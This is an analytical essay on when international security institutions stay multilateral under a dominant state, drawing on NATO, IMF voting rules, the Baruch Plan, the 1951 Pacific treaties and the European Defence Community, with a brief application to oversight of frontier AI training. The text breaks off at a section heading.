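# When International Security Institutions Stay Multilateral Under a Dominant State

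## What makes a security institution multilateral

An international security institution is a standing arrangement through which states defend one another, restrict weapons, or check that each keeps its promises about weapons. Examples include NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance of 32 countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Most such institutions since 1945 have included a dominant state, one whose capabilities the institution cannot do without, and that state has usually been the United States.

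A multilateral security institution can limit its strongest member by making it bargain for consent, but it can also serve that member by lending its policy other members' money and reputation. Alcaro and Ditrych (2014), in *Transatlantic Relations and Security Governance*, see a case for thinking that American leadership through institutions after the Second World War made American power easier to exercise rather than limiting it. They distinguish this leadership from Soviet domination, as seen in the interventions in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open how much an ally of Washington could refuse.

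Founding treaties reveal little about whether a security institution is multilateral. Michel (2024), in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, points out that the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 barely specifies how the allies make decisions, though it requires unanimity to invite a new member. Every ally's veto over almost everything else is the main formal limit on American power in the alliance, but it is a practice that the treaty doesn't mention. The treaty also doesn't mention the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top operational commander, who has always been an American officer and is one of the main channels of American power in the alliance.

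### Counting members, or looking at the rules

Political scientists define "multilateral" in two ways. In 1990, Robert Keohane defined multilateralism by the number of states involved, as "the practice of coordinating national policies in groups of three or more states". *Multilateralism* (2015), a Cambridge University Press book chapter, calls this the most common diplomatic usage and gives a longer version that includes ad hoc arrangements as well as institutions, so three neighbouring states that agree to patrol a strait together for one summer would qualify.

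In his 1992 article *Multilateralism*, Ruggie objected that defining multilateralism by the number of participants is too broad. The League of the Three Emperors, a nineteenth-century pact of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, had enough members to qualify, but he considered it only a set of traditional alliances. The trade system that Hjalmar Schacht devised for Nazi Germany from 1934 is a stronger example. Germany negotiated separately with each partner over which goods to exchange, in what quantities and at what price. It often bought more than it sold, then required the partner to use up the resulting claims by reinvesting in Germany or buying overpriced German goods. Keohane's definition covers the scheme because many states took part. But Germany was a party to every agreement, and a concession to one partner did not extend to the others.

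Under Ruggie's own definition, a multilateral institution coordinates three or more states on the basis of general principles of conduct. These principles specify what to do for a whole class of actions, regardless of the parties' particular interests or the circumstances of the moment. The standard example in trade is most-favoured-nation treatment. When two members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) negotiate a lower tariff, every other member gets it too. This rule makes GATT multilateral, even though the bargaining may be as bilateral as Schacht's was.

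The model for a multilateral security institution is collective security, which no group of states has ever built in pure form. In an ordinary alliance, state A promises to help state B if state C attacks B. In a collective security system, A also promises to help C if B attacks C, so A cannot know in advance which state it will be fighting.

Ruggie draws two corollaries. First, members treat the matter as indivisible, so an attack on Norway counts as an attack on the Netherlands even if the Dutch see no danger to themselves. He insists that states make the matter indivisible by acting as if it were, and that no technical fact does this for them. Second, members of successful institutions come to expect what Keohane called diffuse reciprocity, a rough balance of benefits in the aggregate and over time. A country that sends troops to a distant ally's border this decade does not demand an immediate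 return, but it does expect help of some kind later. Bilateral dealings depend on specific reciprocity, in which each exchange has to balance at the time.

NATO fits only in part. Ruggie calls it a truncated version of collective security, in which a limited group of states formally organised against any attacker but in practice against one. Within the group, he argues, the principles held, because it did not matter which member was attacked and the collective response was to be unconditional. "Unconditional" is too strong, since Article 5, the treaty's mutual-defence clause, lets each ally choose what help it sends. Michel records that the United States insisted on the looser wording to reassure Congress about its power to declare war. The clause is still a general rule, since it gives Luxembourg the same latitude as the United States, but the strongest member shaped it to its own needs.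 Ruggie also remarks in a footnote that American control over nuclear weapons complicates matters, a point that matters more to a question about dominance than the text it accompanies.

Ruggie's definition is still the more useful one for security institutions, provided that the general rules also bind the strongest member. A body whose rules bind everyone except its leader is closer to Schacht's web of bilateral deals than to GATT, however many states belong to it. Ruggie does not expect real cases to meet this demanding standard fully, so "multilateral" is best read as a matter of degree.

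### Consensus, weighted votes and supranational decisions

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes if no member objects. NATO (2023) says the alliance has made all its decisions this way since 1949, without voting, from the North Atlantic Council, its principal political body, down through the committees. For a written decision, the chair can circulate a text, which stands if no ally objects in writing by a deadline. This "silence procedure" is easier for a reluctant government to accept than unanimity, because the government never has to say yes. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* recounts that before the Kosovo air campaign of 1999, every government knew Greece was uncomfortable with going to war, but Greece chose not to object. Michel adds that polls showed 95 percent of the Greek public against the intervention and that Greece stayed out of the combat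 missions. The rule therefore gives weak members a veto and an easy way of not using it. The United States, as the leading member, holds the same veto. When some American senators wanted to abolish the rule in 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that no member, including the United States, would let the alliance decide on defence commitments without its agreement.

Weighted voting allots votes by each member's share of something, usually money, equity or use. The satellite consortium Intelsat used a version of it, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the plainest example. IMF members approve loans and many other matters by simple majority, while major decisions need 70 or 85 percent of the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* puts the American share at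 16.5 percent, enough to block any decision that needs 85 percent. Under the rules set out in the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* (2025), a charter amendment needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block an amendment that would remove its veto.

A state's share of the votes is a poor measure of its power. One common alternative counts how often a member's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose four states hold 40, 20, 20 and 20 votes. If a motion needs 51 votes, the largest state is decisive in 6 of the 12 cases in which any state is, so 40 percent of the votes gives it half the power. If the threshold rises to 61, the largest state gains a veto, since the other three together have only 60 votes, but its share of the power falls to 40 percent because it is decisive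 in only 4 of 10 cases. At 85, every state has a veto and all four have equal power, which amounts to requiring consensus. The IMF follows a similar pattern. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Leech in which American power is much greater than the American vote share and declines steeply as the required majority rises. A leading state should therefore prefer a high threshold if it mainly wants to block decisions and a lower one if it mainly wants to pass them.

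A supranational body can bind a member government without that government's consent. As Alcaro and Ditrych note, European integration has elements of this, since on many subjects a government that loses a majority vote in the European Union's Council must still apply the resulting law. NATO has no such power. Its Secretary General cannot overrule an ally, and Michel stresses that nobody can force an ally to approve a position or take an action against its will. The United Nations Security Council is a hybrid. Nine of its fifteen members can impose sanctions that every UN member must carry out, unless one of the five permanent members votes against. This is supranational authority for most of the world, but closer to consensus for the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, so the effect of a supranational design depends heavily on which states are exempt. Ruggie observes that the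 Americans insisted on their veto as much as the Soviets did.

### Seven questions for each case

Voting rules settle only part of who controls a body. The cases from 1946 onwards call for a longer list:

1. Who decides? The formal rule matters, and so does the preparation. Most NATO bargaining is over before an issue reaches the Council, Michel notes, and in the 1980s and 1990s American, British, French and German officials met beforehand as an informal "Quad".
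2. Who commands or staffs the body? NATO's international staff chair most of its committees, but an American official always chairs the High Level Group, which deals with nuclear policy.
3. Who pays, both into the common budget and for the forces or equipment the body relies on?
4. Who holds the information? An inspectorate that gets its satellite pictures from one member sees what that member passes on. This bears most on verification, the checking by agreed means that a party keeps a commitment.
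5. Have the other members ever refused the leader, or made it change course?
6. Can the leader act outside the body, and at what cost? This is its outside option. Ruggie points out that a dominant state has far more unilateral and bilateral options than any other member.
7. Can the other members act without the leader?

Staff, money and information are channels of informal influence, which works without votes. In NATO, the size of the American financial share depends on what one counts. According to Full Fact's *How much does the US contribute to NATO?*, the United States pays 14.9 percent of the alliance's common budget of about €5.3 billion in 2026, the same share as Germany. Middle East Online's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending* puts the American share of all allied defence spending in 2025 at around 60 percent. Much of that spending pays for American commitments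 elsewhere, so the figure overstates what NATO gets, but the gap between the two shares is still very large. The distinction also helps in judging threats. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, made America's "annual NATO dues" contingent on other countries meeting their spending targets, and in the same speech announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe. If the dues are the common-budget share, they come to roughly €0.8 billion a year, which the other allies could replace, but they could not quickly replace the American forces.

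Refusals also need careful interpretation. In February 2003, with the allies divided over an American-backed war in Iraq, Türkiye asked NATO to plan its defence against an Iraqi attack. France, Germany and Belgium objected. After several days, Belgium and Germany accepted a compromise that moved the request to a committee on which France did not sit, and the plans went ahead. By Michel's account, Washington reacted harshly, but the refusal lasted days and concerned a side issue, and the United States fought the war itself outside NATO. In Afghanistan, NATO did run an operation under the consensus rule, but Michel writes that governments took critical decisions about the war outside the alliance, especially in Washington.

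A veto also does not help members who fear that the leader will do too little. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO*, on the issues facing the July 2026 summit in Ankara, reports that planned American troop reductions have led some European officials to question American reliability. The consensus rule lets those officials' countries block alliance action, but it does not give them the forces and headquarters they would need to defend themselves if the United States did not come to their aid.

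### Multilateral and independent are separate properties

An institution can be multilateral without being independent of its leader. NATO applies one defence clause to all its members, but it would lose most of its military power if the United States left. The League of the Three Emperors was not multilateral, because it had no general principles in Ruggie's sense, but it did not depend on a leader, because each member was a great power that could act without the others. Schacht's web was neither multilateral nor independent of Germany.

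The International Telegraph Union of 1865 comes close to being both. European states gave it common codes, a schedule of tariffs and a permanent secretariat, and it did not depend on one member's capabilities. Telegraphy was an easy subject, however, because it posed what Ruggie calls a coordination problem, in which states care little which rule they adopt so long as all adopt the same one. Security usually sets members' interests against each other, and before 1945 states did not often build multilateral arrangements for issues on which their interests conflicted.

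A dominant state may prefer general rules without strong, independent organisations. Ruggie argues that after 1945 the United States wanted an international order based on general rules but did not seek to give formal organisations extensive independent powers. Scholars disagree about why a strong state accepts such rules, but its acceptance does not show that it has given up control of staff, money or force.

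### Why frontier AI training raises the question

An oversight body for frontier AI training, meaning the computing runs that produce the most capable AI models, would be in this position from its first day. A few firms carry out these runs, and the firms and their compute (the specialised chips and data centres that training needs) are in very few states, chiefly the United States and China. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) applies Ruggie's definition to AI and describes many international frameworks, with only a few states taking an active and continuous part in the most significant ones. A treaty could meet the definition by setting one rule for every training run above a given size, even if its inspectors relied on the leading state for technical staff, access to data centres and knowledge of what the chips were doing. Members of such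 a body would depend on the leading state to let outsiders examine its own firms, whereas NATO's members rely on the United States mainly for protection.

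## The Baruch Plan, NATO and the Asian alliances, 1946–1951

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with punishments that no government could veto. In April 1949 it signed the North Atlantic Treaty with eleven other countries, and each gained a veto over what the alliance would do. In 1951 it made separate defence treaties with the Philippines, with Japan, and with Australia and New Zealand together. Harry Truman was president throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain why these designs differ so much. The other states' fears and what the United States could do without those states explain more of the difference.

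### The American plan for atomic energy

Negotiations took place in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. Its twelve members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

American policy grew out of a State Department study, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who oversaw it. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspectors alone could keep governments from building bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the alternative, an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and run every dangerous plant, while states kept civilian reactors under licence. The Authority would spread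 its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would hold most of them if the scheme collapsed. This was meant to even out the members' outside options in advance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement under the report would rest on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he handed mining and refining back to private industry, insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, and made punishment central to the plan.

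Baruch's speech of 14 June, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences, from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the Authority's work. He wanted no Security Council veto over the punishment of any of them. He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

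Once an adequate system of control was operating, with punishments in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing bombs under the treaty's terms, and give the Authority full information. Until then it would keep its bombs and factories. Baruch left the rule for moving from one stage to the next to a charter that nobody had yet negotiated. Acheson's committee had already advised that the United States could release its secrets in stages, and had treated the timing as a matter of American security.

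Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw after seeing the results. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism publicly in September 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the United States did not know how far its science had progressed or how much uranium and thorium it had, and that Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue.

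The American bargaining position was weaker than it appeared because the country had so few atomic bombs. Almost none of the American officials negotiating over the stockpile knew its size. In January 1946, a group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Truman did not learn how few there were until 1947.

### Gromyko's reply and the December vote

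Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan. The Australian delegation at the United Nations cabled home that he wanted a convention outlawing the production and use of atomic weapons, and that he had read out a full draft. Zaidi and Dafoe summarise its terms. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the convention's entry into force and punish violations under their own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and compliance, and the veto would apply to everything they did.

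By late July Gromyko was complaining of misinterpretation. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions under the Soviet plan too, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. But the Soviet plan kept the veto, so the Council could never have imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union or the United States, the two countries whose compliance mattered most.

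Each plan required the other side to move first. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had its bombs.

There was some movement on substance, but neither side moved on the veto. A cable of 19 December, published by the Wilson Center (1946), appears to be Gromyko relaying the American draft findings to Moscow. In them, the Americans accepted that any system of control had to include a ban on atomic weapons, but held that a ban alone could not protect the countries that obeyed it. The Commission approved the American plan in principle on 20 December, and The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reported that Gromyko withdrew from the discussion.

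The Commission voted on its report ten days later. According to the Australian delegation, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Britain, France, China and the Netherlands were ready in the final debate to accept the text as drafted. Poland stalled. Australia suggested that the two objectors abstain and mark the passages they disliked, and after lunch the Americans pressed for a decision. The report passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the result a tribute to the fairness of the proposal.

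The vote had little effect because the Commission could only make recommendations. Its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The US Energy Department's history *International Control* (OSTI) treats the plan as dead by early 1947, though token debate went on into 1948. American influence had won every vote except those of the Soviet Union and its ally Poland, but the plan was worthless without Soviet participation.

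### Why the Soviet Union refused

Soviet officials had good reason to see the veto clause as an extension of American power. Nine of the eleven countries on the Security Council in 1946 voted for the American plan in the Commission, and the Council needed only seven votes to act. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could expect to lose most arguments with the United States about who had broken the rules. The clause would have bound the United States as well, so it meets Ruggie's test of a general rule, though such a rule can still favour a state with majority support.

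The Authority's staffing and information would also have favored the United States. Baruch wanted an Authority that led the world in atomic knowledge, held the sole right to study atomic explosives, and chose its staff for proven competence. In 1946, most people with that competence had worked on the American bomb. As Authority staff, they would have prospected for uranium and managed plants on Soviet territory. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Stalin as opposed to foreign missions of any kind in the Soviet Union, including inspections.

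Several Americans thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would end whatever the voting rule. Wallace added that the other signatories would then be free to respond as they wished, even by going to war. Foreign delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, but Baruch had promoted it so strongly at home that it was hard for him to drop it. The critics were probably right about the veto, but their argument doesn't answer Wallace's other complaint, about the order of the stages, which would have mattered long before anyone needed to be punished.

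The rival view is that the terms hardly mattered, because neither government would have accepted any workable ones. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined". American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe while their conventional forces shrank, and many expected the monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946, on their account, the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945. Whatever the plan's wording, any monitoring open enough to satisfy the Americans would also have exposed things that the Soviet Union considered vital to its security. The changes they think might have made a difference are remote, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or military parity between the two countries.

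The evidence for this is weaker on the Soviet side, where historians have had less to work with, though more has since come out. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's own papers, most of them about the negotiations in the last three months of 1946. University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as paying careful attention to the talks without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. This cautious description does not show that they would have refused any offer. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but also that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If Stalin's refusal depended on that expectation, it does not show what he would have done if the United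 States had offered to disarm first.

Even so, the rival view is probably right that better terms would not have saved the plan, though they might have changed who took the blame. A plan that kept the veto and brought American disarmament forward would still have needed foreigners inside Soviet uranium mines. This does not refute the Soviet complaint that the plan would have bound the United States last, since it could have done so and still failed for other reasons.

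### A European treaty that the United States joined

NATO's origins were more European than later American dominance suggests. In March 1947 Britain and France signed the Treaty of Dunkirk, which officially guarded against renewed German aggression. Cohen (2025), in *We need allies and collective security*, uses British archives to argue that the Soviet Union was the real worry. British officials kept quiet about this to avoid a Soviet reaction, and the Chiefs of Staff suggested that any wider military arrangement might have to be made "off the record". Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, called the German threat a "convenient myth". By December 1947 his British counterpart, Ernest Bevin, wanted secret military talks to begin soon, with the Americans to follow later.

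The Americans would not commit first. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, had advised that the initiative must come from Europe and that a military guarantee would follow if the Europeans made their project work. When the British ambassador asked early in 1948 for a sign of support to help Bevin persuade the others, Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, replied that the ambassador was asking Washington to "pour concrete before we see the blueprints". On 19 February Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg declared that help against an attack must be automatic and immediate. A Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia later that month convinced the French in particular. On 17 March the five governments signed the Brussels Treaty, in which each promised an attacked member "all the military and other aid and assistance" in its power.

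Cohen takes this sequence as evidence against accounts in which the dominant state designs the alliance. The records support him on who did the drafting. But the five countries could not have held off the Soviet army alone, and Bevin warned the American ambassador that Britain could not hold out for two years while the United States made up its mind. An offer of support on condition that they organise first therefore put them under strong pressure. American officials also had a large say in the membership. They wanted "stepping-stone" countries whose territory mattered for communications and defence. Six of America's eleven founding partners in 1949 (Canada, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Portugal and Italy) had not joined the Brussels Treaty, and Cohen concedes that his theory cannot explain the commitment to them.

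The negotiators bargained hardest over how binding the promise would be. The European governments wanted something close to the Brussels formula, while American planners wanted to keep "maximum freedom of method". A draft of December 1948 would have obliged each party to take "forthwith" such military or other action as was necessary to restore security. In February 1949 leading senators objected that this came too close to committing the country to war without a vote in Congress, and Truman needed their support to ratify the treaty. In the final Article 5, each ally promises to take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The Europeans managed to keep the mention of armed force, but to win the Senate's support the treaty had to let each ally judge what action was necessary.

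Cohen predicts that a strong state joining a group will make the same promise that the members have already made to one another. NATO's Article 5 fits this prediction only loosely, and he accepts in a footnote that it does not commit members to an automatic response. The five Brussels Treaty countries remained bound to one another by that treaty's stronger clause, and to the United States by the weaker Article 5. Domestic politics gave the United States leverage in this bargain that no ally could match, because an alliance without the United States was of little use to any of them.

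The American government spent the second half of 1946 fighting a Soviet veto over atomic control, but it later agreed to consensus in the North Atlantic Council, which gave every member a veto, even Luxembourg. The two vetoes differed in their effects. In atomic control, a veto would have shielded a violator, and the United States had no easy way to punish the Soviet Union by itself. In NATO, a veto could keep the allies from acting together but could not keep the United States from acting alone, and the alliance had no procedure for punishing members anyway. Consensus protected the Europeans from being committed to something they opposed. The Americans gave up little by accepting it, because they were the member best able to act without the alliance.

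### Korea and the first American commander

For its first year NATO was mostly a promise of mutual defence and a set of committees. The existing military organisation in western Europe belonged to the Brussels Treaty countries, whose Western Union Defence Organisation had run a joint headquarters at Fontainebleau, outside Paris, since 1948. The headquarters, under the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery, had few forces to direct.

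After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the allies feared that a Soviet-backed army might also cross the border in Germany and that the treaty alone would not stop it. In December 1950 the Council approved an integrated force and asked Truman for General Dwight Eisenhower to command it as the first Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). His headquarters opened near Paris in April 1951, and the United States sent four more divisions to Europe that year. American officials had tied the offer of troops and a commander to German rearmament, which set off a separate dispute.

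In the same month, the Brussels Treaty countries decided to merge their defence organisation into NATO. Eisenhower's headquarters took over its military work, and Montgomery became Eisenhower's deputy. The treaty stayed in force, including its promise of mutual defence, which was stronger than NATO's. But it no longer had its own command, and the 1954 revision did not create a new one.

European governments wanted an American commander because they feared that the United States would abandon them. An American general in charge of American divisions in Germany made it much harder for the United States to stand aside, and they valued this more than a European headquarters with little to command. In return, they gave the United States more control and lost independence. Before December 1950, five European states had the beginnings of a way to fight without the United States. Afterwards, the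 plans and the chain of command ran through an American officer, though the Council above him still worked by consensus.

### Why Asia got separate treaties

By Cohen's count, the United States made seven defensive alliances with 22 partners between 1949 and 1955. Fourteen of the partners were in NATO. The other eight were in five mostly bilateral alliances in Asia and one multilateral alliance, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) of 1954.

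The terms in the Pacific were also looser and less equal. In the 1951 treaties with the Philippines and with Australia and New Zealand, each party declared that it would "act to meet the common danger" according to its constitutional processes. Japan's 1951 treaty let American forces stay and barred Japan from granting bases to any other country without American consent, but it contained no explicit promise to defend Japan.

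One explanation is that bilateral treaties give a strong state more control over its allies, as Victor Cha argues in *Powerplay* (2016), according to Cohen's summary. An ally with nobody else to turn to is easier to restrain, which matters most when that ally might start a war. Syngman Rhee in South Korea wanted to reunify his country by force, and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan wanted to retake mainland China.

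Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein emphasize identity in *Why is there no NATO in Asia?* (2002). They argue that American officials saw western Europeans as trustworthy partners in a community with a common religion and democratic values, but saw Asians as inferior. They also deny that a particular kind of threat leads directly to a particular kind of institution, even in Europe.

Cohen claims to have found that line. He starts from the strong state's fear of entrapment, in which an ally drags it into a war over interests it does not share. Allies can ease that fear by promising to fight for one another first, because taking on that burden shows that they are serious about defending themselves. They will make the promise when an enemy could plausibly occupy one of them, because the loss of one country makes the next easier to take. Soviet troops in East Germany posed that threat to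 western Europe, but there were none in Japan, so Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines felt no such pressure.

What American officials wanted before the bargaining began is the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. In January 1951 Truman sent John Foster Dulles to the region to encourage a single arrangement covering Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Japan and possibly Indonesia. According to Cohen, American memos in the weeks before the Canberra talks that February consistently refer to one multilateral alliance. This is hard to reconcile with Cha's explanation, if it is meant to cover the treaties of 1951, because a government that wanted bilateral control would not have begun by asking for a multilateral alliance. It also counts against a strict version of the identity argument. Cohen does not deny the prejudice, and quotes Acheson on the Philippine president's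 "puzzled and bewildered" delegation, but Acheson still wanted the Philippines in the pact.

Cha's argument works better for the later treaties, with South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, and Cohen accepts that it explains both well. To that extent, the two accounts explain different cases.

Cohen's explanation depends on why the Pacific governments said no, and his archival material helps answer that. In 1949 Taiwan and the Philippines proposed a Pacific Union but found little interest. A 1950 conference at Baguio in the Philippines, which Australia had at first declined to attend, produced no agreement on security. That year, before the Korean War, the Australian Defence Committee rated the threat to the Pacific as "very limited" so long as the Soviet Union could not displace American influence in Japan. After his trip, Dulles reported that Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines had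 no interest in an alliance with one another.

Another possible reason for the refusal is that the 1951 pact would have tied Australia and the Philippines to Japan, which had bombed Australia and occupied the Philippines within the previous decade. Cohen himself cites the view that many Australians regarded Japan as a "known evil" and the Soviet Union as possibly a lesser one. Western Europeans did not face a similar choice about Germany in 1949, since West Germany was not a founding member of NATO. Neither the Pacific Union nor the Baguio conference included Japan, and both failed anyway, which suggests that Japan was not the only obstacle. But the Pacific Union would have included Chiang's government, which was losing a civil war, so other states had reasons to stay out even if they feared the Soviet Union.

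Cohen's use of Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, is less convincing. He wants to show that the sea alone did not make Asia different. In August 1945 Stalin asked Truman for the right to occupy the island's northern half, and his commanders prepared three rifle divisions for a landing. Cohen argues that if the landing had gone ahead, Japan would probably have been divided like Germany, and America's Pacific partners would have been frightened enough to band together. That may be right, but Stalin readily dropped the plan after Truman refused, so it is weak evidence that the sea was no obstacle.

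The treaty with Australia and New Zealand fits both explanations, so it does not help to choose between them. It is the only one of the 1951 treaties with more than two parties. Hemmer and Katzenstein would expect this because Americans found these two countries more like themselves than any others in the region. Cohen predicts a three-way treaty when the two smaller allies are willing to commit to each other, and Australia and New Zealand were the most willing pair.

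SEATO is a better test. In 1954 the United States did not wait for local initiative, and Cohen admits that this fits poorly with his claim that strong states want their allies to commit first. But he also predicts that an alliance imposed in this way will not last, and SEATO dissolved in 1977. The membership of Thailand, Pakistan and the Philippines is also hard to explain on a strict identity account. Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines joined largely because they feared that the United States would otherwise take its existing treaties with them less seriously. The United States thus relied on its bilateral treaties to create a multilateral organisation, whose members never developed much commitment to one another.

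On this evidence, fear of occupation is the best single explanation of why western Europeans organised themselves and Pacific governments did not, although distrust of Japan probably contributed. American preferences alone cannot explain the difference, since American officials wanted a multilateral pact in both regions. In 1951 the weaker Pacific states turned the pact down, which left Japan and the Philippines each to deal with the United States alone, and Australia and New Zealand to deal with it as a pair.

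## The European Defence Community, 1950–1954

In September 1950 Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, told the European allies that the United States wanted twelve West German divisions in NATO's defences in return for American troops and an American commander. Germany had surrendered only five years earlier, and no ally feared a new German army more than France did. But France also needed the American troops, so it made a counter-offer rather than risk a plain refusal.

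On 24 October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army under common political institutions. Winston Churchill had called for something similar in August, but Pleven's version came from Jean Monnet, the official behind the scheme to pool French and German coal and steel. The Robert Schuman Foundation says the plan was modelled on that scheme, and traces the American pressure behind it to fear of a two-front war in Asia and Europe. Germans would serve in units no larger than a battalion, mixed with other nationalities, and Germany would have no army of its own.

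The United States hesitantly accepted the Pleven Plan in principle, and talks opened in Paris in February 1951. Britain approved of the idea but would join only if the plan became less supranational. On 27 May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating the European Defence Community. By then the negotiators had raised the size of the national units from battalions to divisions, so the plan now included the German divisions that Pleven had wanted to avoid, though under a common authority.

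### How the Community would have worked

The US Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), an unofficial translation, sets out a much deeper union than NATO. The only national forces members could keep were police, bodyguards for the head of state, and troops for overseas territories or for missions in Berlin, in Austria or for the United Nations. All other troops would wear a common uniform, and divisions of different nationalities would serve together in army corps with an integrated headquarters.

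A nine-member Commissariat would run the Community. The governments would jointly choose its members for six-year terms, with no more than two from any country. Members could not take instructions from any government and would decide by majority, with at least four votes in favour. The Commissariat would direct training, draft the budget and place the arms contracts. Nobody in the six countries could make, import or export war materiel without the Commissariat's licence. At its request, a court could fine offenders up to 50 times the value of the goods.

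For most large decisions the Commissariat needed the Council, which had one minister from each government. The required vote depended on the subject:

| Decision | Vote needed in the Council |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Four of the six states, or a tie-break by contributions if they split three to three |
| How to divide spending within the budget | Two-thirds |
| Total budget and each state's contribution | Unanimity |
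| Plans for organising the forces | Unanimity |
| Overruling SACEUR on where to station troops | Unanimity |

The tie-break weighted each state's vote by its contribution, which was the average of its share of the money and its share of the troops. For the first years, the treaty fixed the weights at 3 each for France, Germany and Italy, 2 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 for Luxembourg. A side needed 9 of the 14 votes to win, and only the three large states voting together could reach that number. France and Germany had at most 8 votes with a small partner.

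No state had a veto over ordinary business, so the Community could have bound a member against its will, but each government kept its veto over money. The Commissariat could not tax and depended on contributions that the Council had to approve unanimously. The Community's parliamentary Assembly would have had some influence over the budget, but Federico Fabbrini, a professor of EU law who wants to revive the treaty, overstates it when he argues that the Assembly would effectively have had the last word. Fabbrini (2024), in *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election*, says that a simple majority of the Assembly's members could propose rejecting the budget, but the treaty also required two-thirds of the votes cast. Any government could then ask for a second reading, after which the Assembly's proposal needed the support of two-thirds of the Council.

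### Germany's position

Article 6 barred discrimination among members, and Germany's vote counted as much as France's. Other rules left Germany worse off without naming it. The exemption for overseas forces mainly benefited France, and to a lesser extent Belgium and the Netherlands. France would have kept part of its army, while West Germany, with no colonies, would have put all its soldiers into the common force.

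The arms rules worked in a similar way. The Commissariat could not license the production of certain weapons, including atomic, biological and chemical weapons, in "strategically exposed areas" without the Council's unanimous agreement. West Germany was the most exposed member, as the only one bordering Soviet-controlled territory, so France alone could block production of these weapons there. As worded, the rules would pass Ruggie's test of generality, but their drafters plainly had West Germany in mind.

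West Germany would also have stayed outside NATO, although a NATO commander would have directed its troops. NATO's procedure would have set West Germany's financial contribution until the six members of the Community agreed on another method. The treaty partly remedied this by providing for joint meetings of the NATO and Community councils, where West Germany would have had a seat. Unanimous decisions at these meetings would have bound the Community's institutions.

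Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government accepted these terms partly because they were tied to the return of German sovereignty. West Germany and the Western occupying powers had signed a separate agreement the day before, under which the occupation would end and sovereignty would return only when the Community came into force. In voting on German rearmament, the French parliament would therefore also be voting on German sovereignty.

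### A European force or troops for an American commander

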